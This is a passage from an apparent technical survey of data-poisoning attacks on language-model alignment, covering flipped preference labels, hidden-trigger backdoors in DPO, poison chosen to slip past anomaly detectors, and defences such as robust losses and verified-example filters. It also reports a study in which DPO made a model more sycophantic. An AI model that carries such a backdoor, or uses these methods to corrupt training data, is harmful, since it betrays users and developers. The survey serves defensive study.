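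Testing the steered model on harmful prompts does not require r and would have exposed all eight poisoned vectors. But a drop in refusals does not prove that someone tampered with the data. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors meant only to make models more compliant or make them output JSON also lowered their refusal rates. The clean lowercase vector for Gemma had an attack success rate of 25%.

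### A diffuse shift without an attacker

Ordinary preference data can contain the same kind of shift. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

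Only 11 conversations in the dataset contained a factual correction from the user, and none showed the model giving in to a false one. But in about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one in the same test, so each of these pairs favored a response from the model that gave in more often, whatever the pair's subject.

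When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate was 35%. When they reversed the labels, it was 0.6%, well below the starting point. Training on the preferred responses without the rejected ones produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests the model learned largely from the contrast between the two. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of response writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

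The researchers ranked the pairs by their apparent contribution to the behavior, using a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviors, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs had only a weak effect. Changing the source of the responses made more difference. Training only on the other main part of the dataset, which drew its responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

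## Flipped labels in reward models and direct preference optimization

Reward models and DPO reweight pairs as they learn, whereas a steering vector gives every pair the same weight. The reweighting changes how much a flipped pair influences the trained model and how easily a defender can spot it. For a linear reward, the effect of one flip has an exact formula. Experiments on trained networks only partly agree with this formula, and they don't settle whether flips do more harm among close pairs or clear ones.

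### What one flip does to the gradient

Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w. Let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The margin is then m = w·Δ, and the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(m)

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m). The gradient of the loss with respect to w is therefore

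g = −σ(−m) Δ

Training moves w against the gradient, so a correctly labeled pair pushes w along Δ, with a weight of σ(−m). A flip turns Δ into −Δ and m into −m, which gives

g_flip = σ(m) Δ

g_flip − g = [σ(m) + σ(−m)] Δ = Δ

The two weights add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of the two possible labels. One flip therefore changes the gradient by exactly Δ, whatever the current weights are. Yang and colleagues prove the same result for log-linear DPO, where the change is βΔ.

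Flipping the label removes the pair's push of σ(−m)Δ in the right direction and adds a push of σ(m)Δ in the wrong direction. The table shows this calculation for two pairs with current weights w = (1, 0).

| | Clear pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference Δ | (4, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Margin | 4 | 0.2 |
| Push along w with the correct label | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Push along w after a flip | −3.93 | −0.11 |
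| Loss with the correct label | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Loss after a flip | 4.02 | 0.80 |

With correct labels, the two pairs change the model by about the same amount, because the model already ranks the clear pair correctly by a wide margin and so learns little from it. With flipped labels, the clear pair moves the model in the wrong direction about 36 times as strongly as the close pair. The flip also raises the clear pair's loss from almost nothing to 4.02. Flipping a label always raises the loss by exactly the pair's margin, so flipping the close pair adds only 0.2.

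A defender who removes every pair with a loss above 2 will remove the flipped clear pair but keep the flipped close pair. Without this filter, one clear flip changes the gradient as much as 20 flips like the close one. The filter works only if the model that computes the loss has not learned from the flipped labels.

A small margin doesn't always mean a small difference, though. Consider a third pair with Δ = (0.2, 4), in which the preferred response is slightly better on the feature that w weights and much longer. Its margin is 0.2, so its loss is the same as the close pair's both before and after a flip. But the flip changes the gradient by a vector of length about 4, almost entirely at right angles to w. If an attacker flips many such pairs, all with a longer preferred response, the model learns to favor short responses, and no single loss looks unusual. If the flips are random, the gradient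 changes at right angles to w mostly cancel.

*RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack of this kind in the opposite direction. It flips labels to favor longer responses, but leaves out pairs where the flip would greatly change a clean reward model's loss. The loss changes by the size of the reward margin, so the attack keeps pairs that are close in reward but differ in length.

### Flips that add up

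Each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector, so many flips change it by the sum of their vectors. Yang and colleagues use this to study an attacker who wants training to end at particular weights. The clean gradient is not zero at those weights, so the flips have to cancel it. If every response has features of length at most 1, each flip adds a vector of length at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips, where G is the length of the clean gradient at the target weights. The clean gradient is a sum over all pairs, so for a given target the number of flips needed generally grows with the size of the dataset.

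They tested this on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit comments, with a target that seven flips could reach. Two search methods each found the seven flips. After retraining, the model's response probabilities differed from the target's by a total of 0.012 and from the clean model's by 0.224. The researchers chose a target they knew was reachable, so the test does not show that an attacker could reach an arbitrary one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that, given one poisoned dataset, an attacker can look for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips.

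A defender cannot tell from the length of Δ whether a label is wrong, but can still drop the pairs whose flips would do the most damage. Yang and colleagues tried this in their work on defences, with 160,000 pairs and a 30% poisoning rate. When they flipped the pairs with the longest differences, the trained model had a KL divergence of 0.155 from the clean one. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical.) Dropping the 30% of pairs with the longest differences reduced this to 0.018.

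That test favors the defence, because the attacker and the defender used the same criterion. When the flips were chosen to reach a target, dropping the same number of pairs reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both models in this comparison also had a penalty for moving far from the reference. The targeted flips were not concentrated among the pairs with the longest differences.

In a neural network, the features change during training. The two weights still add up to 1, so the flip has an exact effect at every step, but Δ becomes a gradient that depends on the network's current weights. As a result, attackers and defenders can no longer calculate the total effect in advance.

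### Random flips in trained reward models

For random flips, theory predicts smaller margins in the same order. If people prefer a response with probability p and someone flips a fraction ε of the labels at random, the recorded label favors that response with probability

p′ = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p)

With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model would learn the margin that corresponds to p′. At ε = 0.1, a margin of 4 shrinks to 2.05, 2 to 1.42, and 0.2 to 0.16. Larger margins shrink by a larger fraction, but no pair changes order as long as ε is below one half. This resembles the steering experiments, where label flips mainly shortened the vector.

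Wu tested random label flips on HH-RLHF, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. He trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), at poisoning rates from 0 to 50%, and repeated each condition with three to five random seeds. The average margin on the test pairs halved at a poisoning rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

DeBERTa's result fits the formula if its clean margins were typically around 2.7. Gemma's does not, because at ε = 0.326 the formula leaves at most 1 − 2ε, or 35%, of any margin, and Gemma kept half. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. Another possible explanation is that the formula assumes the model fits the noisy labels fully, and one pass through the data may not be enough for that.

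Much of the change in DeBERTa's rankings did not appear in its accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost and how many test pairs it ranked differently from the clean model. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Rankings changed | From right to wrong | From wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
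| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the model reversed its ranking of one pair in nine, but nearly as many reversals brought it into agreement with the evaluation labels as out of agreement. Those labels are noisy, so a change toward agreement is not always an improvement.

The model trained on 50% flips had no preference signal to learn from, but its scores still rose with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The ordinary correlation between length and reward was 0.16 in the clean model and 0.29 at 30% flips. Random flips can therefore strengthen a bias that a trained network already has, which the formula does not predict.

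Otherwise, the model mostly lost confidence. The share of test pairs that it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero when half the labels were flipped, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not grow.

Wu also used the corrupted models to choose responses. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 responses, selected one with each reward model, and scored the selection with the clean model. Choosing with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while choosing with the 50% model gave no improvement over a random pick. But every corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the responses were steadily improving.

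*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models trained on labels with several levels of preference got gradually worse as more of the labels were randomized. When half the labels were random, the models scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward models. With two-way labels, making half of them random would flip only about a quarter. When all the labels were random, the models scored 0.532 and 0.452, which is about chance. Safety scores held up well, while scores for reasoning and difficult chat questions fell further, so a single average can hide which scores fell most.

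### Tests that found the corruption

Two kinds of test detected the flips. McNemar's test compares two models by counting the test pairs that only one of them ranks correctly. At 10% flips, the table implies about 520 pairs that only the clean model got right and 445 that only the corrupted model did. That difference is about 2.5 times what chance would typically produce. In Wu's repeated comparisons, the test detected 10% flips 64% of the time and 20% flips every time.

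The other test compared the rankings of five clean models with those of five corrupted ones and detected every level of corruption, including 10%. Developers rarely have clean models for such a comparison. A company that trains one reward model on one dataset cannot tell whether its accuracy of 66% would have been 67% without corruption.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Accidental flips are probably more common when the two responses are similar. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a noise model with this property and describes it as more realistic than uniform noise. Similarly, when Wu told 15 language models acting as judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected, they were more likely to accept the false claim if their original preference was weak.

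In his human experiment, people missed 91% of such swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. In about a third of the swap trials, the written reason still matched the response the person had originally chosen, which gave a clue to the swap even though the person had not objected.

Wu compared close and clear pairs by flipping the labels of either the 30% of training pairs with the lowest margins or the 30% with the highest. Flipping the lowest-margin pairs changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the highest-margin pairs changed 23%, slightly more than the 20% from random flips. In both architectures, flipping the lowest-margin pairs nearly eliminated the average margin, while flipping the highest-margin pairs left most of it intact.

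This is the best evidence that inconspicuous flips can do more damage than conspicuous ones, but it contradicts the linear theory. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the earlier calculation for steering vectors applies. Flipping the clearest 30% of pairs reverses the learned direction if their margins are twice the average, while flipping the closest 30% shortens it by only 6% if their margins are a tenth of the average.

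Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. This holds for correct labels in a partly trained model, where a pair's gradient weight is 0.45 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Flipping the labels changes these weights to 0.55 and 0.98, so the pair with the wider margin now has the larger weight. Wu's explanation doesn't account for this incorrect signal that flips add, only for the correct signal they remove.

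Wu defines the margin in the usual way and reports it for the test pairs, but he does not state which model ranked the training pairs, or whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative.

If "lowest" means most negative, most of the lowest 30% would be pairs where the model disagrees with the label, since DeBERTa disagreed with about a third of the test labels even without added flips. Flipping these labels would make them agree with the model, which should enlarge the margins and change few rankings. If "lowest" means closest to zero, the labels in that group are already close to random, and flipping them should change little. Neither reading predicts the observed damage. The results would fit the theory if the two conditions were swapped, so repeating the experiment and publishing the scores used to rank the pairs would be useful.

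### Poisoning DPO with a hidden trigger

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, found that flipping clear pairs was more effective. They used 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained a clean model with DPO and ranked the pairs by the margin it gave them. Then they flipped the pairs with the largest margins and trained a new model.

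In their main experiments, they also added a trigger, a fixed phrase at the end of each poisoned prompt. An attacker uses a trigger so that the model behaves normally unless a prompt contains the phrase. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's responses to prompts with the trigger were after five passes through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Randomly chosen pairs | Pairs with the largest margins |
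|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 selected pairs (0.5%) had the same effect as roughly 1,700 random ones (4%). The advantage was smaller on the other measure, a clean reward model, where the score was 2.46 with selected pairs at 0.5% and 3.02 with random pairs at 4%. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, selecting the pairs made no clear difference.

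The trigger explains why so few poisoned pairs are enough. Every training prompt that contains the phrase has a flipped label, so the poisoning rate among those prompts is 100%. A network can learn one rule for prompts with the phrase and another for the rest, in which case the clean pairs do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

Without a trigger, flipped pairs counteract clean ones, and flipping the 25% of pairs with the largest margins had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. This fits well with the linear theory, in which random flips bring the average margin to zero at 50%, and flipping that 25% does the same if those pairs have twice the average margin. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 25% impractical for an attacker.

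They also tested four filters on data with triggers:

- A spectral filter on the model's last layers found no clear separation.
- Clustering the pairs by their gradients produced mostly mixed clusters. The few clusters that consisted mainly of poison contained one to five pairs each.
- Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison.
- Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison chosen by margin, but little of the randomly chosen poison.

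The last two results seem to contradict the worked example, in which a flipped clear pair had a very high loss. They probably differ because the losses were computed with different models. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a model already trained on the poisoned data. It had learned to reverse its preferences when the trigger was present, so the flipped labels matched what it had learned and were easy to predict. A clean model would probably have given the same pairs a high loss, because the attack had selected pairs with large clean margins.

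Even the filter that caught 60% of the poisoned pairs would not have solved the problem. If 5% of the data were poisoned, the poisoned pairs it missed would still make up about 2.2% of the filtered dataset. In the same model, Mistral, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to produce clearly harmful responses when the pairs were chosen rather than random.

An attacker needs access to the target model or a similar one, because the top-ranked pairs vary between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A longer preprint of the study, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), compares DPO with the older method of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. When pairs were chosen at random and given a trigger, the attack needed a poisoning rate of about 4–5% against either method. In earlier work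 on the older method, choosing pairs by their reward gap had not helped the attacker. The researchers suspect that learning in two stages weakens such attacks, but they did not test this.

Models trained with a smaller β were easier to poison. A flip changes the gradient by βΔ, and the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights must move to balance that change, is proportional to β². The weights therefore shift by an amount roughly proportional to 1/β.

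### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Fu and colleagues measured this growth in PoisonBench. In one of their attacks, GPT-4o mini rewrote the preferred responses to mention a target such as Tesla or Donald Trump, and a trigger sentence followed each poisoned prompt. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and counted how often three models mentioned the target. For Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Tesla, the fitted equation was

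log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction. With natural logarithms, each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The predicted frequency is 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 78% at 5%. In the main experiment, 3% poison raised the frequency by 5.6 percentage points, close to the prediction.

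A curve of this shape could arise if each poisoned pair adds a similar amount to the logit of the target word. Equal additions to a logit multiply a small probability by equal factors, until the probability approaches 1. The probability that the model writes the target word can therefore grow exponentially with ε, even though the mixture formula for the learned direction is linear in ε.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior. Their equations give little support for this at the lowest rates, since a poisoning rate of 0.1% would raise Llama 3's mentions of Tesla by only about 15%, from 0.06% to 0.07%. The quality of the fit also varies, and for Llama 3 and Trump the equation predicts an impossible frequency of 189% at a poisoning rate of 3%. Their graph has logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line on it would mean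 a power law instead of exponential growth. The effect clearly increases with the poisoning rate, but the shape of the curve is uncertain.

PoisonBench also includes an attack that combines label flips with a trigger, at a rate of 5%. Each flip trained the model to prefer the response that was worse on one quality, such as helpfulness. The researchers favored pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality, because flips in such pairs are harder to notice. These pairs resemble the pair (0.2, 4) in the worked example, which has a small margin and a large difference in one respect.

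With the trigger present, these flips lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points across the 22 models. For scale, clean models scored about 63 in a related test. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points. Without the trigger, scores changed by no more than about 3 points. Close pairs can therefore do considerable damage if they differ in the same direction, but PoisonBench does not compare them with clear pairs, so it does not show which kind does more.

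Larger models were not consistently safer. When the attack inserted names, the average success rate rose from 8% in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 78% in the 14-billion-parameter version, but fell from 2.3% to 0.7% between two sizes of Yi 1.5. Gemma's greater tolerance of random flips in Wu's experiment may therefore be weak evidence of resistance to targeted poison. A larger model may be better at averaging out random errors but quicker to learn a trigger.

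### Why the experiments can disagree

The DPO study and Wu's experiment partly agree. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared flipping clear pairs with flipping random ones and never flipped the closest pairs. In Wu's results too, flipping clear pairs changed slightly more rankings than random flips did. But flipping clear pairs was twice as effective as random flips in DPO without a trigger, while in Wu's reward models it damaged the average margin much less than random flips did.

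Part of this difference may come from the measures used. Wu counted changes in the ranking of existing responses, while Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the harmfulness of new ones. Flipping the labels of close pairs could reverse many near-ties without making any response harmful. But near-ties cannot account for all of Wu's result. If the flips had reversed only the closest 30% of test pairs, at most 30% of the rankings would have changed, and the average margin would hardly have moved.

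The scores also differ, since only DPO's margin depends on a reference model. Even when the scoring method is the same, the clearest pairs depend on the model, as the small overlap between the top pairs of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma shows. A pair that is clear under one score could be close under another, so "flip the clear pairs" may mean different things in the two studies.

The same poisoning rate can also damage some trained networks more than others. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did not flip labels but gave some prompts the response pairs that belonged to other prompts. With half the data mismatched, a model trained mainly on short, direct tasks lost nearly everything it had learned, while a model trained on multi-step tasks kept much of its improvement on familiar problems.

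None of these differences explains why flipping low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both of Wu's reward models. A direct test would use an independent reward model to rank the pairs in one dataset by margin, then flip equal numbers of close, clear and random pairs in separate versions of the dataset. Both a reward model and a DPO model would be trained on each version. The test would also match close and clear pairs on the length of Δ, to separate the effect of a small margin from that of a large sideways difference.

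## Detectors and robust losses when the corruption looks clean

Defences against poisoning differ in what the defender has to know. Some use only the suspect dataset and look for unusual pairs. Others also assume that a well-trained model will give wrong labels very low probability. The rest need outside information, such as verified examples. Defences for steering vectors also differ in this way, since a robust mean assumes a clean majority and removing a protected direction requires knowing it. When corrupted pairs resemble clean ones, detectors without outside information find few of them and may remove far more clean pairs than poisoned ones.

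### Scoring pairs for oddness

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested six detectors on preference data for image generators, where each pair is two images for the same prompt. They altered the preferred images so slightly that people still saw an ordinary picture, but a reward model's image encoder registered a concept missing from the prompt. For example, they tied prompts about fruit to strawberries. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with DPO put strawberries in 97% of its pictures for fruit prompts, up from 6%.

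The labels in these pairs are correct by ordinary standards. Annotators preferred the altered image to a poorer alternative in 92% of 120 pairs, and flagged fewer than 1% of the altered images as anomalous. Filters that drop close pairs would not help either, because the attacker deliberately chooses pairs with a clear winner.

One of the detectors was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point x lies from the mean μ, relative to the spread of the data in each direction:

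D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Another method was the isolation forest, which splits the data at random values until each point is alone. Unusual points usually need fewer splits. Duan and colleagues applied both methods to the encoder's representation of the preferred image, and then to the difference between the two images' representations. They also used a reward model trained on clean data to look for unusually low rewards and margins. They expected an altered image to score low because its hidden concept did not match the prompt.

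The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random poisoned pair as more anomalous than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show the share of poisoned pairs each detector found when it wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of clean pairs.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Preferred image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
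| Isolation forest | Preferred image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Difference between images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest | Difference between images | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward z-score | Reward of preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward z-score | Margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

If the clean and poisoned scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.808 would mean detecting 34% of the poisoned images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 14% at 1%. The measured rates are much lower, which suggests that the poisoned images were somewhat more unusual than an average clean image but rarely as unusual as the most extreme clean ones.

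Even this result may partly reflect the test setup. The poisoned images came from one generator and the clean ones from 18, so Duan and colleagues suspect that the detector was partly detecting the generator's style. The near-chance result for differences fits this explanation, because subtracting one image from the other would cancel much of their shared style.

The isolation forest did worse than guessing, possibly because the poisoned images covered only six themes and formed a compact group. The defender in these tests used clean pairs, which a real defender might not have, to set the thresholds and train the reward model.

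### Ten thousand pairs, 300 of them poisoned

Suppose 300 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs (3%) are poisoned. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the better of the two reward detectors flags 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, or about 26, along with 485 clean ones. Only about one in 20 flagged pairs is poisoned, and removing all 511 lowers the poisoning rate from 3% to 2.9%.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Poisoning rate afterwards |
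|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of preferred image | 5% | 26 | 485 | 2.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred image | 5% | 71 | 485 | 2.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred image | 1% | 19 | 97 | 2.8% |
| Isolation forest, difference | 5% | 3 | 485 | 3.1% |
| Hypothetical detector that finds all poison | 5% | 300 | 485 | 0% |

In every row except the last, the remaining poison exceeds the 2% that was enough for the strawberry attack. The isolation forest raises the poisoning rate because it removes a larger share of the clean pairs than of the poisoned ones.

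Poisoned pairs are rare, so even a good detector flags mostly clean pairs. The hypothetical detector in the last row catches every poisoned pair, yet 62% of the pairs it flags are clean. For half the flagged pairs to be poisoned, the detection rate would have to be about 32 times the false-alarm rate, but the best ratio in the tests was 6.4.

Having people review the flagged pairs and put the clean ones back would normally fix this, but it would do little here because the annotators found almost nothing wrong with the altered images. Text might be easier or harder to check than images, but the language-model audit of edited steering texts also caught fewer than 2% of the poisoned ones.

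### Losses that give up on badly fitting pairs

A developer can also keep every pair in the dataset and change how much each one influences training. DPO weights a pair with margin m by σ(−m), so a badly wrong label keeps its full influence. In robust statistics, a method is called redescending if a point's influence falls back towards zero as its fit gets worse.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that neither DPO nor four of its variants have this property. They then construct a loss that does, called Hölder-DPO. In their analysis, the weight that determines a pair's influence is

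w(m) = σ(m)^γ σ(−m)

where γ controls how quickly the loss gives up on a pair. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the researchers use 2 by default. The table compares the two losses for a model that has already learned the correct margins. Only the relative sizes within a column matter.

| Pair | Margin of the labeled preference | DPO weight | Hölder-DPO weight (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct label | 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
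| Close, correct label | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Close, flipped label | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Clear, flipped label | −4 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |

The flipped clear pair has about 55 times the weight of a correctly labeled one under DPO, and about 1/55 of the weight under Hölder-DPO. But under Hölder-DPO, the flipped close pair still has 82% of the weight of a correctly labeled one.

The training loss approximates one term with an average over the dataset, which turns σ(−m) into σ(−m)². At γ = 2, this gives a flipped pair exactly the same weight as a correct pair with the same margin. Clear pairs have almost no weight under either label, while flipped close pairs keep their full weight.

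Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong without a clean dataset. If the wrong labels have no influence, the model fits only the clean fraction of the data, 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by a free scale factor and find the value that fits best, which should be close to 1 − ε. They then rank the pairs by the probability the model gives each label and flag the lowest-ranked pairs, as many as the estimated number of wrong labels.

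In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels at random. With γ = 2, the method estimated that 24% of the labels were wrong, and 93% of the pairs it flagged really were flipped. Removing those pairs would eliminate about 2,200 of the 4,000 flips and leave a poisoning rate of about 24%. With γ = 6, the estimate rose to 41% and the precision fell to 83%. Removing the flagged pairs would then eliminate about 3,400 flips, along with about 690 correct labels, and leave a poisoning rate of about 10%. A developer who doesn't know the true rate would have trouble choosing between these settings.

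The loss also improved larger models. In a test on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred a 12-billion-parameter model's responses to the reference responses 65% of the time after Hölder-DPO and 60% after DPO.

### Why flipped close pairs escape

To estimate the number of flips, Fujisawa and colleagues need what they call the tail-contamination assumption. It requires the correct model to give the flipped labels almost no probability:

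E[σ(m_flip)^γ] ≈ 0

Here m_flip is the margin of the flipped label under the correct model, and the average runs over all flipped pairs. If flipping reverses a margin of 4, the probability is 0.018, and squaring it (γ = 2) gives 0.0003. If flipping reverses a margin of 0.2, the probability is 0.45, and squaring it gives 0.20.

A larger γ doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 8, the flipped close pair contributes only 0.002, but a correctly labeled close pair contributes only 0.008. Close pairs would then have almost no effect, whether or not their labels were right.

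In the Bradley–Terry model, honest annotators choose the worse response 45% of the time when the margin is 0.2, so a flipped label on one such pair looks like ordinary disagreement. Flips can still be visible in a large group. Among 1,000 such pairs, about 450 honest labels would favor the worse response, give or take 16. If someone flipped all the labels, about 550 would. A defender who knew the true margins would notice the excess but could not tell which labels to correct. Wu's tests for random flips likewise detected corruption only in the dataset as a whole.

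The experiments barely tested this case. Before flipping any labels in the film-review test, Fujisawa and colleagues dropped every pair whose two responses differed in reward by 0.1 or less. Detection was nearly perfect in another test, but GPT-4 had written the preferred responses in that dataset, so most pairs probably had a clearly better response.

A redescending loss should also do little against poison that a model fits well. A clean model would often agree with the labels on Duan and colleagues' altered images, and a network trained on poisoned pairs with a trigger phrase can also fit their labels well. Duan and colleagues similarly argue, without testing it, that regularizing a reward model may shrink the learned effect but still leaves the images ranked in the order the attacker wants.

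### Twenty-two verified images

A few examples of known status can make detection much easier. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the defender has 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are poisoned. The researchers trained a network on a different dataset to place similar images close together, then gave every remaining image a score:

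ĝ = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sⱼ is its similarity to the image being scored, and τ controls how strongly the nearest examples dominate. The defender removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. This calculation requires no fitting to the 22 examples, which are far too few to train an ordinary classifier.

The dataset contained 500 images that an attacker had altered slightly without changing their labels. Across nine attack settings, the method removed 769 to 995 images, including at least 480 of the poisoned ones on average. Roughly half or more of the removed images were therefore poisoned, and the method wrongly removed only about 0.6–1% of the clean images. In some of the same tests, a rival filter that used no verified examples removed about 20,000 images, fewer than 100 of them poisoned.

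The method did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It also did less well against four attacks that used a trigger, which still succeeded 13–46% of the time.

The clean examples have to cover the whole dataset. When Han and colleagues chose them at random rather than taking equal numbers from each class, the method removed 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of about 200. Preference datasets lack such clear classes, so a developer would need verified pairs from many topics and styles, including rare ones.

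Finding the first poisoned examples is also hard. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. A verified example is more likely to come from investigating an incident. In UltraFeedback, for instance, one response had a top score but a scathing critique, and it could have served as a reference for finding others.

Nobody has shown that the method works for preference pairs. It relies on the poisoned examples resembling one another, and an attacker could make them more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. The verified examples also have to be correct. Some defences that rely on a larger clean set fail when less than 1% of that set is poisoned.

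### A proof that effective poison is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove a result that seems to rule out undetectable poison. It concerns trigger attacks on labeled data, such as a small patch that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Their test compares a model trained on a clean dataset with one trained on a suspect dataset, in three steps:

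1. For a given input, find how unusual each possible label would be under each model, compared with that model's reference examples.
2. For each model, keep the labels that are not among the most unusual fraction ε. (In this proof, ε is a threshold and not the poisoning rate.)
3. Flag the input if the two sets of labels have nothing in common.

If the attack works, the suspect model's label set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set excludes it, so the sets do not overlap. If the two datasets were independent and each exchangeable (shuffling the examples does not change their joint probability), the probability of no overlap would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or just under 10% at ε = 0.05. A reliable attack produces disjoint sets more often than that, so Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that effective poison cannot be exchangeable with clean data.

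In their experiments, detection improved as the attack became more effective. On a traffic-sign dataset, the weakest attack succeeded 1.5% of the time, and the test missed at least 99.5% of the poisoned images. The strongest attack succeeded almost every time, and the test missed 1.4–14.3%, depending on the threshold.

This is consistent with the earlier Gaussian example, in which an attacker shifts the mean by 0.25 and no test on the suspect data alone can detect the shift. A defender with a trusted sample can compare its mean with that of the suspect data. If the defender knows which direction to check and the suspect dataset is large, about 140 trusted points give a 90% chance of detecting the shift at a 5% false-alarm rate.

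If the developer does not know the direction, the number of trusted pairs needed rises by a factor of about 64 in 4,096 dimensions, to roughly 9,000 before constant factors. A developer with 9,000 trusted pairs could build a steering vector from those alone and discard the suspect data. The proof shows that a test exists, but the test may require so much trusted data that a developer who had it would not need the untrusted dataset.

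Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data their test needs, and leave open whether individual poisoned examples could follow the same distribution as clean ones. They tested only image classifiers. For preference pairs, the labels would be "first response preferred" and "second response preferred". Both are plausible when the two responses are close in quality, so the two models' sets would usually overlap and the test would detect nothing.

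### Looking inside the reward model

Knowing what a poisoned pair might be about can partly replace trusted examples. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 16,384 features. They found the features that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, then kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety, including one that responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

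Each response's score is the sum of its safe features minus the sum of its unsafe ones, all divided by the response's length. A pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A low value means the label favors the less safe response.

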